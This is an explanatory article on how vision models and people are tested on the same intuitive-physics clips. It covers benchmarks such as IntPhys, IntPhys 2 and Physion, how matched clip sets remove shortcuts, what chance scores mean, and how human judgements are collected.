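# Testing machines and people on the same physical events: how closely vision systems match human intuitive physics

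## Intuitive physics and the tests that people and machines share

Intuitive physics is people's fast, untaught understanding of how objects behave. People expect a cup to stay on the table when they look away, a ball to bounce off a wall instead of sinking into it, and a badly stacked pile of plates to fall. Psychologists have studied these expectations in adults, and in infants by timing how long they look at impossible events. Computer scientists now show the same kinds of events to machines that process video, so researchers can test people and models on the same clips.

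*When it all falls down*, a paper on how intuitive physics relates to spatial thinking, describes three things the ability lets people do. They can tell what rests on what in a scene, what is attached or loose, and which things are heavy. They can predict how likely different outcomes are, for instance that a rolling pen will probably drop off the table but may stop just short. They can also infer past events, such as concluding from a track in the sand that a ball rolled past. The shared tests draw mostly on prediction and much less on inferring past events.

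### The principles

Researchers usually break intuitive physics into principles and test them one at a time. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, compare this to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks each small part separately. They warn that a system can still fail even if each part works. The definitions below follow Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, and Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*.

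| Principle | What people expect | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Objects go on existing out of sight, and do not pop into or out of existence | The keys are still in the drawer after it shuts |
| Continuity | Objects travel along an unbroken path | A cyclist riding behind two parked vans shows up in the gap between them |
| Solidity | Two objects cannot occupy the same space | A mug stops at the tabletop |
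| Immutability | Objects keep their shape and colour | A red cup does not come out of the cupboard as a blue bowl |
| Support | Objects stay put on a surface and fall when they lose it | A plate pushed too far over the counter's edge tips off |
| Gravity | Objects with nothing under them fall | A spoon that slips from the hand goes down |
| Inertia | Lifeless objects do not change their motion by themselves | A marble on a flat floor does not suddenly turn left |
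| Collision | An object moves when a similar moving object hits it | A parked shopping trolley rolls when another runs into it |

The principles in the table overlap, and their names vary between papers. Bordes and colleagues use "immutability" for what Garrido and colleagues call shape and colour constancy. Support and gravity differ mainly in whether the experimenter pushes an object off a platform or drops it in mid-air. Solidity and continuity are hard to separate when a screen hides the action, because a ball that turns up beyond a hidden wall has either passed through the wall or jumped from one side to the other without crossing the space between. Garrido and colleagues relabelled one benchmark's "continuity" clips as permanence because the set-up was closer to the permanence tests in other benchmarks. Comparing scores on a single principle across benchmarks therefore requires checking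 the clips as well as the labels.

### Two kinds of shared test

In a plausibility judgement, the viewer watches a whole event and decides whether it could happen in the real world. In a simple example from Bordes and colleagues, a silver ball rolls down a path with a brick in the way. The ball should hit the brick and change course, so a clip in which it carries straight on shows an impossible event. If the brick is removed, the ball should carry straight on.

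In outcome prediction, the viewer sees only the beginning of an event. Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Physion*, marked one object in a simulated scene red and another yellow, played the first 1.5 seconds, then removed the picture and asked people whether the two would touch by the time everything came to rest. Depending on the scene, contact indicates whether a tower fell, a bowl held a ball, or a ring was attached to a post. Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, make the same distinction in their survey of 16 benchmarks, listing IntPhys under judging physical feasibility and Physion under predicting contact.

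One reason Riochet and colleagues preferred to test plausibility is that scores for forecasting the next image are hard to interpret. A model might place every object correctly and still get the textures wrong, and many real outcomes are partly random. Asking a model to choose between possible and impossible events avoids most of these problems.

But the two tests need different knowledge, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. In a Physion scene, both possible endings obey the laws of physics. Whether the third domino reaches the fourth depends on spacing, height and speed, so the viewer needs these quantities as well as the principles in the table. A system could reject every clip in which a ball vanishes and still fail to predict where a ball will stop.

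A model can also predict contact well but do poorly at telling possible events from impossible ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, found that V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, was about as accurate as people on Physion, while Bordes and colleagues found it not far above chance on the possible and impossible clips in *IntPhys 2*. Memory may explain the difference. The *IntPhys 2* clips all involve something that goes out of view, so they demand more short-term memory than many contact scenes, where a viewer can sometimes predict contact from the layout of the opening frames, for example when one object is already heading straight for the other.

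That contrast is suggestive, but some of the gap may come from the method. Li and colleagues used thousands of labelled clips to train a probe, a small classifier that reads an answer out of a model's fixed internal features. Bordes and colleagues used the model's own prediction error, with no such training, and tested a different size of the model.

The vision models did clearly better when Bear and colleagues let their probes use the whole clip than when the probes had only the opening 1.5 seconds. The models' features carried information about which objects were touching, but they were much less useful for predicting which objects would touch.

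### The systems under comparison

Five kinds of system turn up in this research, and they differ most in what they predict and in what they receive as input.

V-JEPA is the main example of a latent-prediction model. Its encoder turns video into features (numbers that summarise what is in the picture), and its predictor fills in the features of a missing part. Researchers train it on ordinary, unlabelled video with blocks blanked out. Because the features are a summary, the model can drop unpredictable fine detail. At test time, the model predicts the features of the coming frames, and researchers measure how far the prediction is from the features of the frames that actually follow. This prediction error is the surprise score.

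A pixel-prediction model is trained on a similar task, but it predicts the pixels themselves. VideoMAEv2, the usual example, has to restore missing patches of the image, so it is penalized for errors in the grain of a wooden table as well as errors in a ball's position. Garrido and colleagues chose it as a comparison because its training otherwise resembles V-JEPA's, although the two models were not trained on the same videos.

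Vision-language models such as Gemini and Qwen-VL take in a video and a written question, and answer in text. They learn mostly from text and are not trained to predict video, so they have no surprise score to measure. Garrido and colleagues instead showed the models two clips and asked which one broke the laws of physics. A wrong answer is hard to diagnose because, as Riochet and colleagues point out, a system could have excellent physical expectations and fail to connect them with language.

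Video generators commonly make footage by diffusion, in which a model learns to turn noise into a picture step by step. It is difficult to judge their physics from their output because physical errors get mixed up with poor image quality. *LikePhys* (2025) avoids this problem by adding noise to a physically valid clip and a matching invalid one, then using the generator's error in removing the noise to estimate which clip it treats as more likely.

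The last kind of model, the simulator, receives the positions of objects directly instead of images and computes what happens next. Programmers write the physics of some simulators by hand, as in a video game. Other simulators learn it. Bear and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which represent objects as linked particles and learn how the particles move. These networks received the exact three-dimensional state of the scene, including surfaces hidden from the camera. No person or vision model has that information, so it would be unfair to rank the networks against people on accuracy alone. But they can help locate a vision model's failure. If a simulator succeeds where a vision model fails, the vision model probably has trouble extracting objects from pixels. This was the main conclusion Bear and colleagues drew about the vision models of 2021.

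### Two accounts of how people do it

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have a mental "intuitive physics engine", comparable to the software that moves objects in a game. Perception supplies a rough three-dimensional layout, with some uncertainty about where each object is. The engine picks one layout consistent with that uncertainty, may add a small push such as a draught or a bump, and simulates gravity, friction and collisions in short time steps. It repeats this with slightly different layouts and averages the results. For the question "will this tower fall?", the judgement is the average proportion of blocks that fell.

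Battaglia and colleagues tested the idea on 60 random towers of ten blocks, which people rated from 1 to 7. The two most important settings in the model were a blur in each block's position, which worked best at a fifth of the block's shorter side, and an outside force about as strong as a light tap. With these settings, the model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, compared with only 0.64 for a simulation of the exact physics with no blur or outside force. One delicately balanced tower shows why. It stands, but nearly every slightly shifted version of it falls, so the noisy model rated it as unstable, as people did. They estimated that a person needs only about three to seven simulation runs for each judgement.

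On the rival account, people judge from visible cues or rules of thumb rather than by simulating what will happen. In the version from developmental psychology, a child who has seen a half-supported cup fall will expect a half-supported plate to fall too. Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*, tested a purely visual version. Adults and children aged five and six saw a tilted object at the edge of a table and judged whether it would fall onto the table or to the ground. A simple classifier that used no simulation, only the angle of tilt and the object's centroid (its balance point), gave judgements that shifted from object to object much as people's did, although it lacked their tendency to expect a fall too early.

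Battaglia and colleagues had already tried to explain people's judgments of their towers with cues such as the number, position and height of the blocks. The cues fitted people's answers worse than the simulation engine did in every experiment, and the researchers had to tailor them to each new question. The engine kept the same settings when the question changed from whether a tower would fall to which way it would fall. The best argument for simulation is that one mechanism covers many questions about unfamiliar scenes. The tilted object is a much narrower case, with one object and two possible answers. Its balance point very nearly determines the answer, so cues can be enough there even if they are not for a table full of blocks.

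Human mistakes do not settle whether people simulate physical events or apply rules, though people often treat them as decisive. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review, notes that misconceptions often persist even when people handle real objects, and suggests that they overextend a general rule learned from pushing and lifting things. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, reply in effect that errors rule out only a perfect simulation. Game engines also take shortcuts, such as replacing a detailed shape with a crude one when checking for collisions. Rules could also be more general than the cup-and-plate kind. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* allows that a core set of rules might be as flexible as simulation if they described physical behaviour across many kinds of scene.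 People may well do both, since Gizdov and colleagues cite recent evidence that people blend simulation with more abstract reasoning, depending on the task.

### Three things "match" can mean

A claim that a model matches people may mean that it is as accurate as people are, makes the same errors, or works the same way. Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, and "human-level" usually refers to it.

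A person and a model can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 75 out of 100 yes-or-no clips right. If they miss the same 25, they agree on every clip. If they miss 25 different ones, they agree on only 50. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, assuming each answers yes half the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 62 or 63 clips and kappa will be about 0.25, because both are right most of the time. A kappa a little above zero is therefore not evidence that they share mistakes.

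People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a model's disagreement with people should be compared with the disagreement among people. Li and colleagues split their human raters into two halves, whose majority answers differed on about 5% of the Physion clips. V-JEPA 2 had nearly the same accuracy as people but differed from the human majority on about 26% of the clips.

A model's errors can be compared with people's only where people make errors. People are almost always right on the *IntPhys 2* clips, so there are few human errors to compare. On Physion they are wrong about a quarter of the time, and most people reliably misjudge some scenes. A flawless simulator would get those scenes right and so match human judgement poorly. Designers of a comparison need to decide in advance whether the goal is correct physics or human-like physics, because when a model is already highly accurate,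 further gains in accuracy can make its judgements less like people's.

The hardest question is whether the machine works the same way as a person, and scores alone cannot answer it. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics* (2026) points out that benchmark performance does not fully separate sensitivity to physical structure from a general ability to model motion. Looking inside the model gives only part of the answer. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) separates the question of what a probe can read out of V-JEPA 2's features from the question of whether the model's own prediction error picks out violations. Li and colleagues think their result fits a model that relies more on regularities in the scene than on simulation, but they allow that something like forward simulation may exist in parts of the model their probes did not reach.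 Different errors do not prove a different mechanism, either. A simulator with exact positions could run the same computation as a person and still make different errors, because its input lacks the noise in human perception.

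## Building clips that only physical understanding can sort

A model can tell possible clips from impossible ones without understanding any physics if the clips also differ in some other way. For example, if every impossible clip shows a ball going through a wall and every possible clip shows a ball on an open floor, a model that only detects walls would score 100%. Researchers call a cue like the wall a shortcut. They try to remove shortcuts by building matched sets of clips, where each cue appears equally often in possible and impossible clips.

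### The ball and the brick

The silver ball and brick example from *IntPhys 2* is a set of four clips, called a quadruplet. The clips cover every combination of whether a brick lies in the ball's path and whether the ball turns aside or rolls straight on.

| | Ball turns aside | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| Clear path | Impossible | Possible |

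A system that registers only the brick has to give both clips in the top row the same answer. One clip is possible and the other is not, so the system gets exactly one right. The same is true of the bottom row, so the system scores exactly 50% on every quadruplet, whatever rule it uses. A system that registers only the ball's path gets the same score, because it has to give both clips in each column the same answer.

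A single matched pair gives less protection. With only the top row, the rule "straight on means impossible" scores 100% without using the brick. *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by varying the setting across its 25,000 matched pairs. Some barriers are solid and some have an opening, so getting past a barrier is ordinary in some pairs and impossible in others. But the builder has to balance those cases across the whole set, whereas a quadruplet balances them by construction.

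Quadruplets also cancel out separate preferences for each cue. The relative score that Riochet and colleagues use for IntPhys tests whether a system gives the two possible clips a higher total plausibility score than the two impossible ones. Suppose a system just adds a number for the setting (*b* for brick, *c* for clear) to a number for the path (*t* for turning, *s* for straight). The possible clips total (*b* + *t*) + (*c* + *s*) and the impossible clips total (*b* + *s*) + (*c* + *t*), which is a tie. The formula as printed counts an error only when the possible total is strictly lower, so a system that gave every clip the same score would have no errors. Counting a tie as half right would fix this.

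A system can still sort a quadruplet correctly without understanding physics if it has learned which combinations are possible. The rule "impossible unless there is a brick and the ball turns" classifies three of the four clips correctly, and a memorised table of the combinations classifies all four. Learning such a rule takes labelled examples of impossible events, so Riochet and colleagues included only possible events in their training set of 15,000 videos. Melnik and colleagues give a more general reason for leaving out impossible clips, which is that a model trained on them might pick up a statistical feature unrelated to plausibility.

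### What guessing earns

Random guessing classifies a single clip correctly 50% of the time, both clips of a pair 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and all four clips of a quadruplet 6.25% of the time. Counting a set as correct only when every clip in it is right also lowers the score of a model that favours one answer, as the table shows for sets with equal numbers of possible and impossible clips. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

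| What has to be right | Coin flip | Always "possible" | "Possible" 80% of the time, at random | Right on 80% of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Both clips of a pair | 25% | 0% | 16% | 64% |
| All four clips | 6.25% | 0% | 2.6% | 41% |

Real models have biases this large. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-Omni picked A in about 80% of its valid replies to questions with two options, A and B.

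Pair scoring still gives credit to a system that never detects the brick. A system that registers only the ball's path gets both clips right in one row of the brick table and both wrong in the other. It therefore scores 50% of pairs, twice the 25% expected from guessing. If all four clips have to be right, its score drops to zero.

"Pair accuracy" can also mean two things. If the model judges each clip separately and must get both right, chance is 25%. If it only has to pick the less plausible clip, or if researchers compare its surprise scores for the two, chance is 50%. A reported 55% could therefore be a decent result or barely above chance, depending on which measure was used.

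A test also needs enough items to distinguish a model's score from guessing. When chance is 50%, guessing scores within about 98/√*n* percentage points of 50% in 95% of tests, where *n* is the number of independent items. Villar-Corrales and colleagues give a band of 4.3 points either side for the 506 pairs in the main part of *IntPhys 2*, and about 9 points for most of its individual principles, so a model that scores 58% on one of those principles may well be guessing.

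### How six benchmarks build their clips

IntPhys creates its clips in sets of four by editing. In the object permanence test, a scene begins with one or two objects, a screen rises to hide them, and the scene ends with one or two objects. Joining each beginning to each ending makes four clips. The number of objects stays the same in the possible clips and changes in the impossible ones. Both kinds use the same frames, so in principle only the order of events separates them. Riochet and colleagues also vary the difficulty. The change happens in plain view or behind the screen, the objects stay still or move in one of two ways, and there are three settings for the number of objects. In the harder kind of motion, an impossible clip contains two violations that undo each other, such as an object appearing and later vanishing, so comparing the start of the clip with the end would not reveal them.

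Bordes and colleagues kept the quadruplets for *IntPhys 2* but changed how objects go out of sight, because they thought the artificial rising walls had lowered people's scores on the original. In some of the new clips a sheet of fabric, a hot-air balloon or a rotating cup hides the object. In others the camera moves away and comes back. Objects stay hidden for longer than in IntPhys, InfLevel or GRASP. The set has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds, in three parts:

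- The debug set has 60 videos of five very simple scenes, for calibrating a model.
- The main set has 1,012 videos at three levels of difficulty, with public answers.
- The held-out set has 344 videos, all with moving cameras and at the hardest level. Bordes and colleagues keep the answers private and score submissions through a leaderboard.

*IntPhys 2* is deliberately small, even though the whole set took only an hour to render. People had to design each task by hand, and extra renders would mostly have repeated the same scenes while giving models more material to overfit.

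*Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (Weihs et al., 2022) introduced InfLevel, which tests continuity, solidity and gravity. Ai2, which released it, describes it as evaluation-only. Its laboratory part has 1,116 pairs for continuity, 450 for solidity and 1,182 for gravity, so its solidity scores are the noisiest.

*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) covers eight concepts and events with plausible and implausible versions of simulated scenes. In one clip, a ball appears beyond a hidden barrier, which could violate either solidity or continuity. The clip fairly tests whether a system detects that something impossible happened, but a correct answer can't show which principle the system used.

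*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) uses clips from nine existing sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and earlier intuitive-physics tests, to make about 55,000 multiple-choice examples. Each example has a partner with a similar-looking video and the same question, but the opposite answer. A model that relies on the wording alone gives the same answer to both, so it gets every pair wrong. This protects well against shortcuts in the text, but less well against shortcuts in the picture, because the two videos are not identical. Many of the questions are also unrelated to plausibility. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics* kept only the intuitive-physics questions that it could turn into yes-or-no judgements of plausibility, so that it could test video models that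 have no language component.

*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses Physion's contact question, so both endings are physically possible. The two videos in each pair look identical in the first frame of the prediction phase but end differently because an object is heavier, more slippery, bouncier or softer in one than in the other. For example, a heavy domino may stay up when another one hits it, while a light one would fall and touch the target.

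The viewer has to learn the hidden property from an earlier part of the video. In some scenarios this part ends with the objects in the wrong place, for example with both dominoes on the floor. A curtain then hides the objects while they return to a starting position, and moves away. The training videos include these rearrangements so models can learn to expect them. There are nine scenarios, and 96 test pairs for each of the four properties.

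| Benchmark | Clips in a matched set | What differs within a set | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Four | Which beginning joins which ending | Rendered, plain |
| InfLevel, laboratory part | Two | Whether the event breaks the principle | Filmed |
| GRASP | Plausible and implausible versions | Whether the event breaks the principle | Simulated |
| *IntPhys 2* | Four | The setting and the outcome | Rendered, plain to cluttered |
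| Minimal Video Pairs | Two, with one question | A small change that reverses the answer | Mixed, from nine sources |
| *Physion++* | Two | A hidden property, and so the outcome | Rendered |

### What each choice costs

Test clips can be rendered or filmed. Rendering lets researchers change one thing in a scene and leave the rest alone, and an impossible event takes no more work to render than a possible one. Filming an impossible event requires a conjuring trick, and two takes never match exactly. But models have mostly learned from real footage, so a low score on rendered clips might only mean that the clips look unfamiliar to the model.

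Villar-Corrales and colleagues made both filmed and rendered clips for IntPhys-X, a benchmark that combines sight and sound. They built quadruplets by taking two clips that differ in one respect, such as two drum strikes versus three, and swapping the soundtracks. When matching sounds to materials, Google's Gemini-4 Argon got 79% right on filmed clips and 58.5% on rendered ones, while people scored above 90% on both. The researchers suspect that models remember how familiar objects usually sound, which helps much more with real recordings than with tightly matched renders. If so, the score on filmed clips overstates the model's physical understanding. But the gap could also arise because the renders look unfamiliar, and the two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

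Success in a plain scene may not carry over to a cluttered one, as the drop in model scores from IntPhys to *IntPhys 2* suggests. Failure in a cluttered scene is hard to interpret, because the model may simply have lost track of the object. Including both kinds of scene helps show whether clutter is the problem. The easy clips in *IntPhys 2* show coloured shapes on a tiled floor, while the hard ones show objects such as suitcases and air-conditioning units, sometimes with leaves moving in front of the camera. A model that does well on the easy clips and badly on the hard ones probably has trouble seeing what is in the scene. If it fails on both, clutter is not the main problem.

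**Fixed or moving camera.** With a fixed camera, the background stays still and something has to move in front of the object to hide it, which can look contrived. A moving camera hides objects more naturally, but it also changes nearly every pixel between frames, so a model's prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to physics. A change in the object may also have an ordinary explanation, since somebody could have swapped it while the camera was pointing elsewhere. That may partly explain why people were 97% accurate on the immutability clips with a fixed camera and 90% accurate with a moving one.

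**Memory.** Some video models take only 16 frames at a time. Spread over a ten-second clip, those frames are about 0.6 seconds apart and can miss a quick collision. At eight frames per second the motion is smooth, but the frames cover only two seconds, so the model may have no record of an object that went behind a screen three seconds ago. The videos in *Physion++* last 13 to 20 seconds, which Tung and colleagues list as one possible reason for the models' poor results. The best precaution is to show the same violation both in plain view and behind a screen, as IntPhys does. A model that detects only the visible version captures some of the physics but fails at memory or tracking.

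### Real video against generated video

Video generators make many physical mistakes, so they are an easy source of impossible events. But if every impossible clip in a test is generated and every possible clip is real, a model can get every answer right by detecting generated video. It could rely on flickering textures, smeared edges, an odd frame rate or a different kind of compression. Such a model would also reject a generated clip of a ball bouncing normally, but the test can't reveal this error because it contains no such clips.

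If we redraw the brick table with the clip's source and the soundness of its physics as the two factors, two of the four cells are empty. Generated clips with correct physics are fairly easy to add, since people can pick them out. Real clips of impossible events require a conjuring trick or an edit, and an edit can leave traces of its own.

Taking both kinds of clip from one source is usually simpler. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* uses synthetic video in which a program inserts the violations, so the possible and impossible clips can share a renderer. Both kinds can also come from one video generator if people sort its output into possible and impossible, but the clips with bad physics may also have worse picture quality.

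Asking the model to ignore appearance is not enough. Bordes and colleagues sensibly told vision-language models that the videos came from a simulator and that they should judge the events, not the quality of the simulation, but a model may not follow such an instruction. The size of the problem also depends on the generator. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) treats looking real and understanding physics as separate questions, and a generator's videos can become more realistic without their physics improving. So two tests with equally bad physics could differ greatly in difficulty because one used a newer generator.

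### Checks to run before release

**Simple image statistics.** Carefully matched clips can still contain a shortcut, and those in IntPhys had one for years. Its impossible clips join the beginning of one render to the end of another. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that the noise in the two renders differs by about one or two grey levels out of 255, so it changes at the join. When a screen hides the event, the noise changes seconds before the screen comes down and reveals the violation.

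To test how well this revealed the impossible clips, they wrote a detector that does not represent objects or motion. It finds the first frame where the two clips of a pair differ, checks which clip's static background changes more at that moment, and labels that clip impossible. It was right on 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. Matching the frames had not helped, because the clue was in the join between frames and only the impossible clips had a join.

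Their repaired version, IntPhys v1.1, copies pixels from the possible clip into the impossible one wherever the two differ by no more than three grey levels. Their own model's score fell from 99.4% on the original clips to 70.8% on the repaired ones. A builder starting from scratch could instead put a join in all four clips, so that its presence no longer distinguishes the possible clips from the impossible ones. Brightness, file size, clip length and the amount of change between frames are worth testing in the same way, and each test takes only a few lines of code.

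**Untrained networks.** A network with random weights has learned nothing about objects. If it beats chance when scored the same way as the real models, either the clips or the scoring procedure is flawed. The builder should run several such networks, because one may score well by luck, and compare their scores with the range expected from guessing on that number of clips. If the test will use probes, the builder should also train probes on the random networks. Random features still carry much information about the image, and a probe can use a shortcut in them that would not show up in a surprise score.

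The builder should also test a model on one frame at a time, and then on the whole clip with its frames shuffled. In the ball-and-brick example, if the brick stays in view, a late frame may show both the brick and where the ball ended up, so that frame alone could be enough to answer. The clip may still be a reasonable test of solidity, but it should not be called a test of memory. This check would not have caught the noise in IntPhys, since no single frame there was suspicious.

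A related check is to cut the part of the video that the answer should depend on. Tung and colleagues removed the opening section, which reveals the hidden property. On deformability, one vision model scored 61.5% with that section and 59.9% without it, so it was hardly using the property.

For the *IntPhys 2* debug set, Bordes and colleagues rendered each clip three times, with tiny differences such as the shape of a cloud. A model gets credit only if it is right on all three renders. A model that guesses independently on each render would get credit 12.5% of the time, but one that guesses once and repeats its answer would get credit 50% of the time, so this check measures stability more than knowledge.

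A builder needs to compare all of these scores with the same model's accuracy on the whole clip. A single-frame score of 60% is alarming if the model gets 62% from the whole clip, but much less so if it gets 95%. *Video-Index* (2026), which used shortcut attacks to audit 115 video benchmarks, takes a similar reference from the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 32 frames of each video, or on 128 frames for long-video benchmarks where the 32-frame accuracy is close to chance.

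## Collecting adult judgements, and what they show

Calling a model "human-level" requires a human score on the same clips, and that score depends heavily on how researchers collect it. People are right about 74% of the time on Physion and 96% of the time on IntPhys 2. Most of that gap probably comes from the questions, since predicting where a domino will land is harder than noticing that a ball has vanished, but some comes from how the two teams prepared participants and combined their answers.

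### Three protocols

Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people for Physion through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person saw 150 clips from one of the eight kinds of scene. The opening frame stayed on screen for two seconds while the two target objects flashed red and yellow. People then watched the 1.5 seconds of motion and answered the yes-or-no question about contact. Before the test, they did ten practice clips, and after each one they saw the whole event and learned whether they had been right.

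For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes and colleagues used raters from Moravia, a commercial annotation service. The raters watched each ten-second clip to the end and scored it from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). They had first seen ten clips in which everything behaved normally, and they knew only that some of the later clips might contain errors.

Riochet and colleagues used a cheaper version of the same procedure for the original IntPhys. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each for about seven minutes of work.

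| | Physion | IntPhys | *IntPhys 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800, from Prolific | 540, from Mechanical Turk | Paid annotators |
| Clips per person | 150 | 40 | Up to 96 |
| People per clip | About 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Preparation | Ten practice clips with feedback | Eight possible clips | Ten possible clips |
| Answer | Yes or no | 1 to 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Human score | Average person | Average error rate | Majority vote |

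### One person or a vote of three

The last row of the table matters more than it might seem. Suppose three people each judge 80% of clips correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of clips (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so their majority vote is right on 89.6%. A model that scored 85% would be more accurate than each person but less accurate than their majority vote.

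Reversing the same calculation gives an estimate of individual accuracy. Three equally accurate, independent raters would produce the 96.4% majority score on the main part of *IntPhys 2* if each judged about 89% of clips correctly. The 92.4% on the held-out set corresponds to about 83% each. If the raters tended to miss the same clips, individual accuracy would be closer to the majority score. A typical rater therefore probably judged between 89% and 96% of the main clips correctly, which makes the published figure a high estimate of one person's accuracy.

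Voting removes only the errors that people don't share. On a clip that 30% of people get right, a majority vote of three people is right only 21.6% of the time. Bear and colleagues found that fewer than a third of people were right on 10% of the clips in Physion, and between one third and two thirds were right on another 22%. If a vote of the whole group were right on half of that 22%, it would be right on about 79% of all clips, only five points better than the average person. If a hundred people each had an independent 74% chance of being right on every clip, their majority would almost never be wrong, so the majority's errors on Physion come from mistakes that people share.

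Pooling also inflates agreement. Li and colleagues compared the majority answers of two halves of the Physion raters and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. If 75% of people say yes to a clip, two groups of 50 will nearly always both have a yes majority, but two individuals will give the same answer only 62.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.91 is therefore the ceiling for agreement between two crowds, and a single person compared with a crowd would fall short of it.

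### Screening, practice and viewing conditions

Bear and colleagues dropped 112 of their 800 participants, or 14%, under a rule they wrote before collecting the data. They removed people who gave the same answer more than 12 times in a row, alternated between yes and no for at least 24 clips, got fewer than four of the ten practice clips right, or were far slower or far less accurate than the rest. Some screening makes sense because random clicking doesn't measure intuitive physics, but removing people for low accuracy also raises the human score.

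Screening seems to have had little effect in this case, adding perhaps half a percentage point to the human average. Li and colleagues reanalysed 120,450 responses, which matches 803 people answering 150 clips each, so their data apparently include the people whom the rule excluded. Their human average is 74.2%, while the eight scenario scores that Bear and colleagues report average 74.8%.

The Physion paper contains a larger discrepancy. Its main text gives overall human accuracy as 71%, which does not match its table. V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% in Li and colleagues' test, which is slightly better than people according to the main text and slightly worse according to the table.

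Practice also affects people's scores. Ten clips with feedback are enough to make the Physion question clear and give people a rough idea of how heavy or slippery things are in the simulator. They can't teach much more, because the practice scenes left out the distracting objects and the obstacles that block the view in the real test. A model's probe gets far more training, since the standard Physion procedure fits it to 1,000 labelled clips from each scenario.

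The normal clips that open *IntPhys 2* show raters how the simulator draws shadows and movement, so that they don't mistake an odd-looking render for an impossible event. The raters saw no impossible examples beforehand and got no feedback, so the preparation could not have taught them which violations to look for.

Bordes and colleagues also had each rater judge all four clips of a scene, in random order, to keep the answers consistent. A rater who has seen the silver ball turn aside in one clip and roll straight on in another can compare the two, but a model can't when it judges one clip alone. The main set has 253 scenes, so a rater could have seen 96 clips from 96 different scenes for the same money. A smaller problem is that they don't say how they converted the four-point scale into "possible" and "impossible", though splitting it down the middle is the obvious choice.

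How long people can look at an image may matter more than any of this. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on 960 questions about still images. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and got the question either before or after it. Accuracy ranged from 66.9% when they glimpsed the image and then got the question to 81.0% when they got the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark the range was 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who had only glimpsed the images, but only six beat the people who got the question first and had unlimited time.

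Those questions had little to do with physics, so the sizes may not apply to video. But in Physion, people know the question and get a single short look at the scene, which they have to remember while they answer. Letting them replay the 1.5 seconds would probably raise their score, at least in scenes with many parts.

### What people get right

Clutter hardly affected people's accuracy on *IntPhys 2*. They scored 96.2% on the easy clips, 97.8% on the medium ones and 95.5% on the hard ones. They judged permanence almost perfectly, scoring 100% with a fixed camera and 99.3% with a moving one. A moving camera reduced their accuracy more on continuity, from 99.0% to 94.4%. Across the four principles, people averaged about 98% with a fixed camera and 95% with a moving one. The held-out clips all have moving cameras and busy scenes, so the camera probably accounts for part of the drop to 92.4%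 on those clips.

People looked much less impressive on the original IntPhys, especially when a screen hid the crucial moment.

| What changes in the impossible clips | Errors when visible | Errors when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The number of objects (permanence) | 18% | 30% |
| An object's shape | 22% | 30% |
| An object's path (continuity) | 28% | 47% |

When objects moved behind the screen, adults' error rates on continuity reached 51% to 52%, no better than guessing. (The paper's text gives this result for visible events, but its table and explanation both place it behind the screen.) Riochet and colleagues attribute such failures to limited attention, even though the scenes never had more than three objects.

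When everything was visible, people found clips with two violations that cancel out easier than clips with one, presumably because they had two chances to notice. The advantage disappeared when a screen hid the violations. Riochet and colleagues suggest that people then only checked whether the start and end of the clip matched, which they do when two violations cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but the data give it little support, because the error rates for one and two hidden violations differ by only about a percentage point.

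Some of the errors probably have nothing to do with physics. People were wrong on 13% of the permanence and shape clips with a single still object where any change happened in plain view. An attentive adult should find those clips trivial, so the figure looks like a rough measure of haste or inattention among people paid $1 for 40 clips.

The rise in human accuracy from IntPhys to *IntPhys 2* is therefore hard to interpret. On permanence with a hidden change, it rose from 70% to at least 99%. If three people were each right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right 78% of the time, so voting could explain about eight points of that rise. Bordes and colleagues blame the artificial rising walls in the older clips for the lower score, and they may be right. But the newer study also used different raters, who saw all four clips of each scene, and the published scores don't show how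 much each difference contributed.

Physion is difficult for people even under good conditions. These are Bear and colleagues' scores by scenario:

| Scenario | What happens | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | Objects roll or slide across a surface | 88.3% |
| Collide | Two objects may run into each other | 80.9% |
| Contain | Bowls and similar objects hold others | 76.7% |
| Support | A stack stands or falls | 76.3% |
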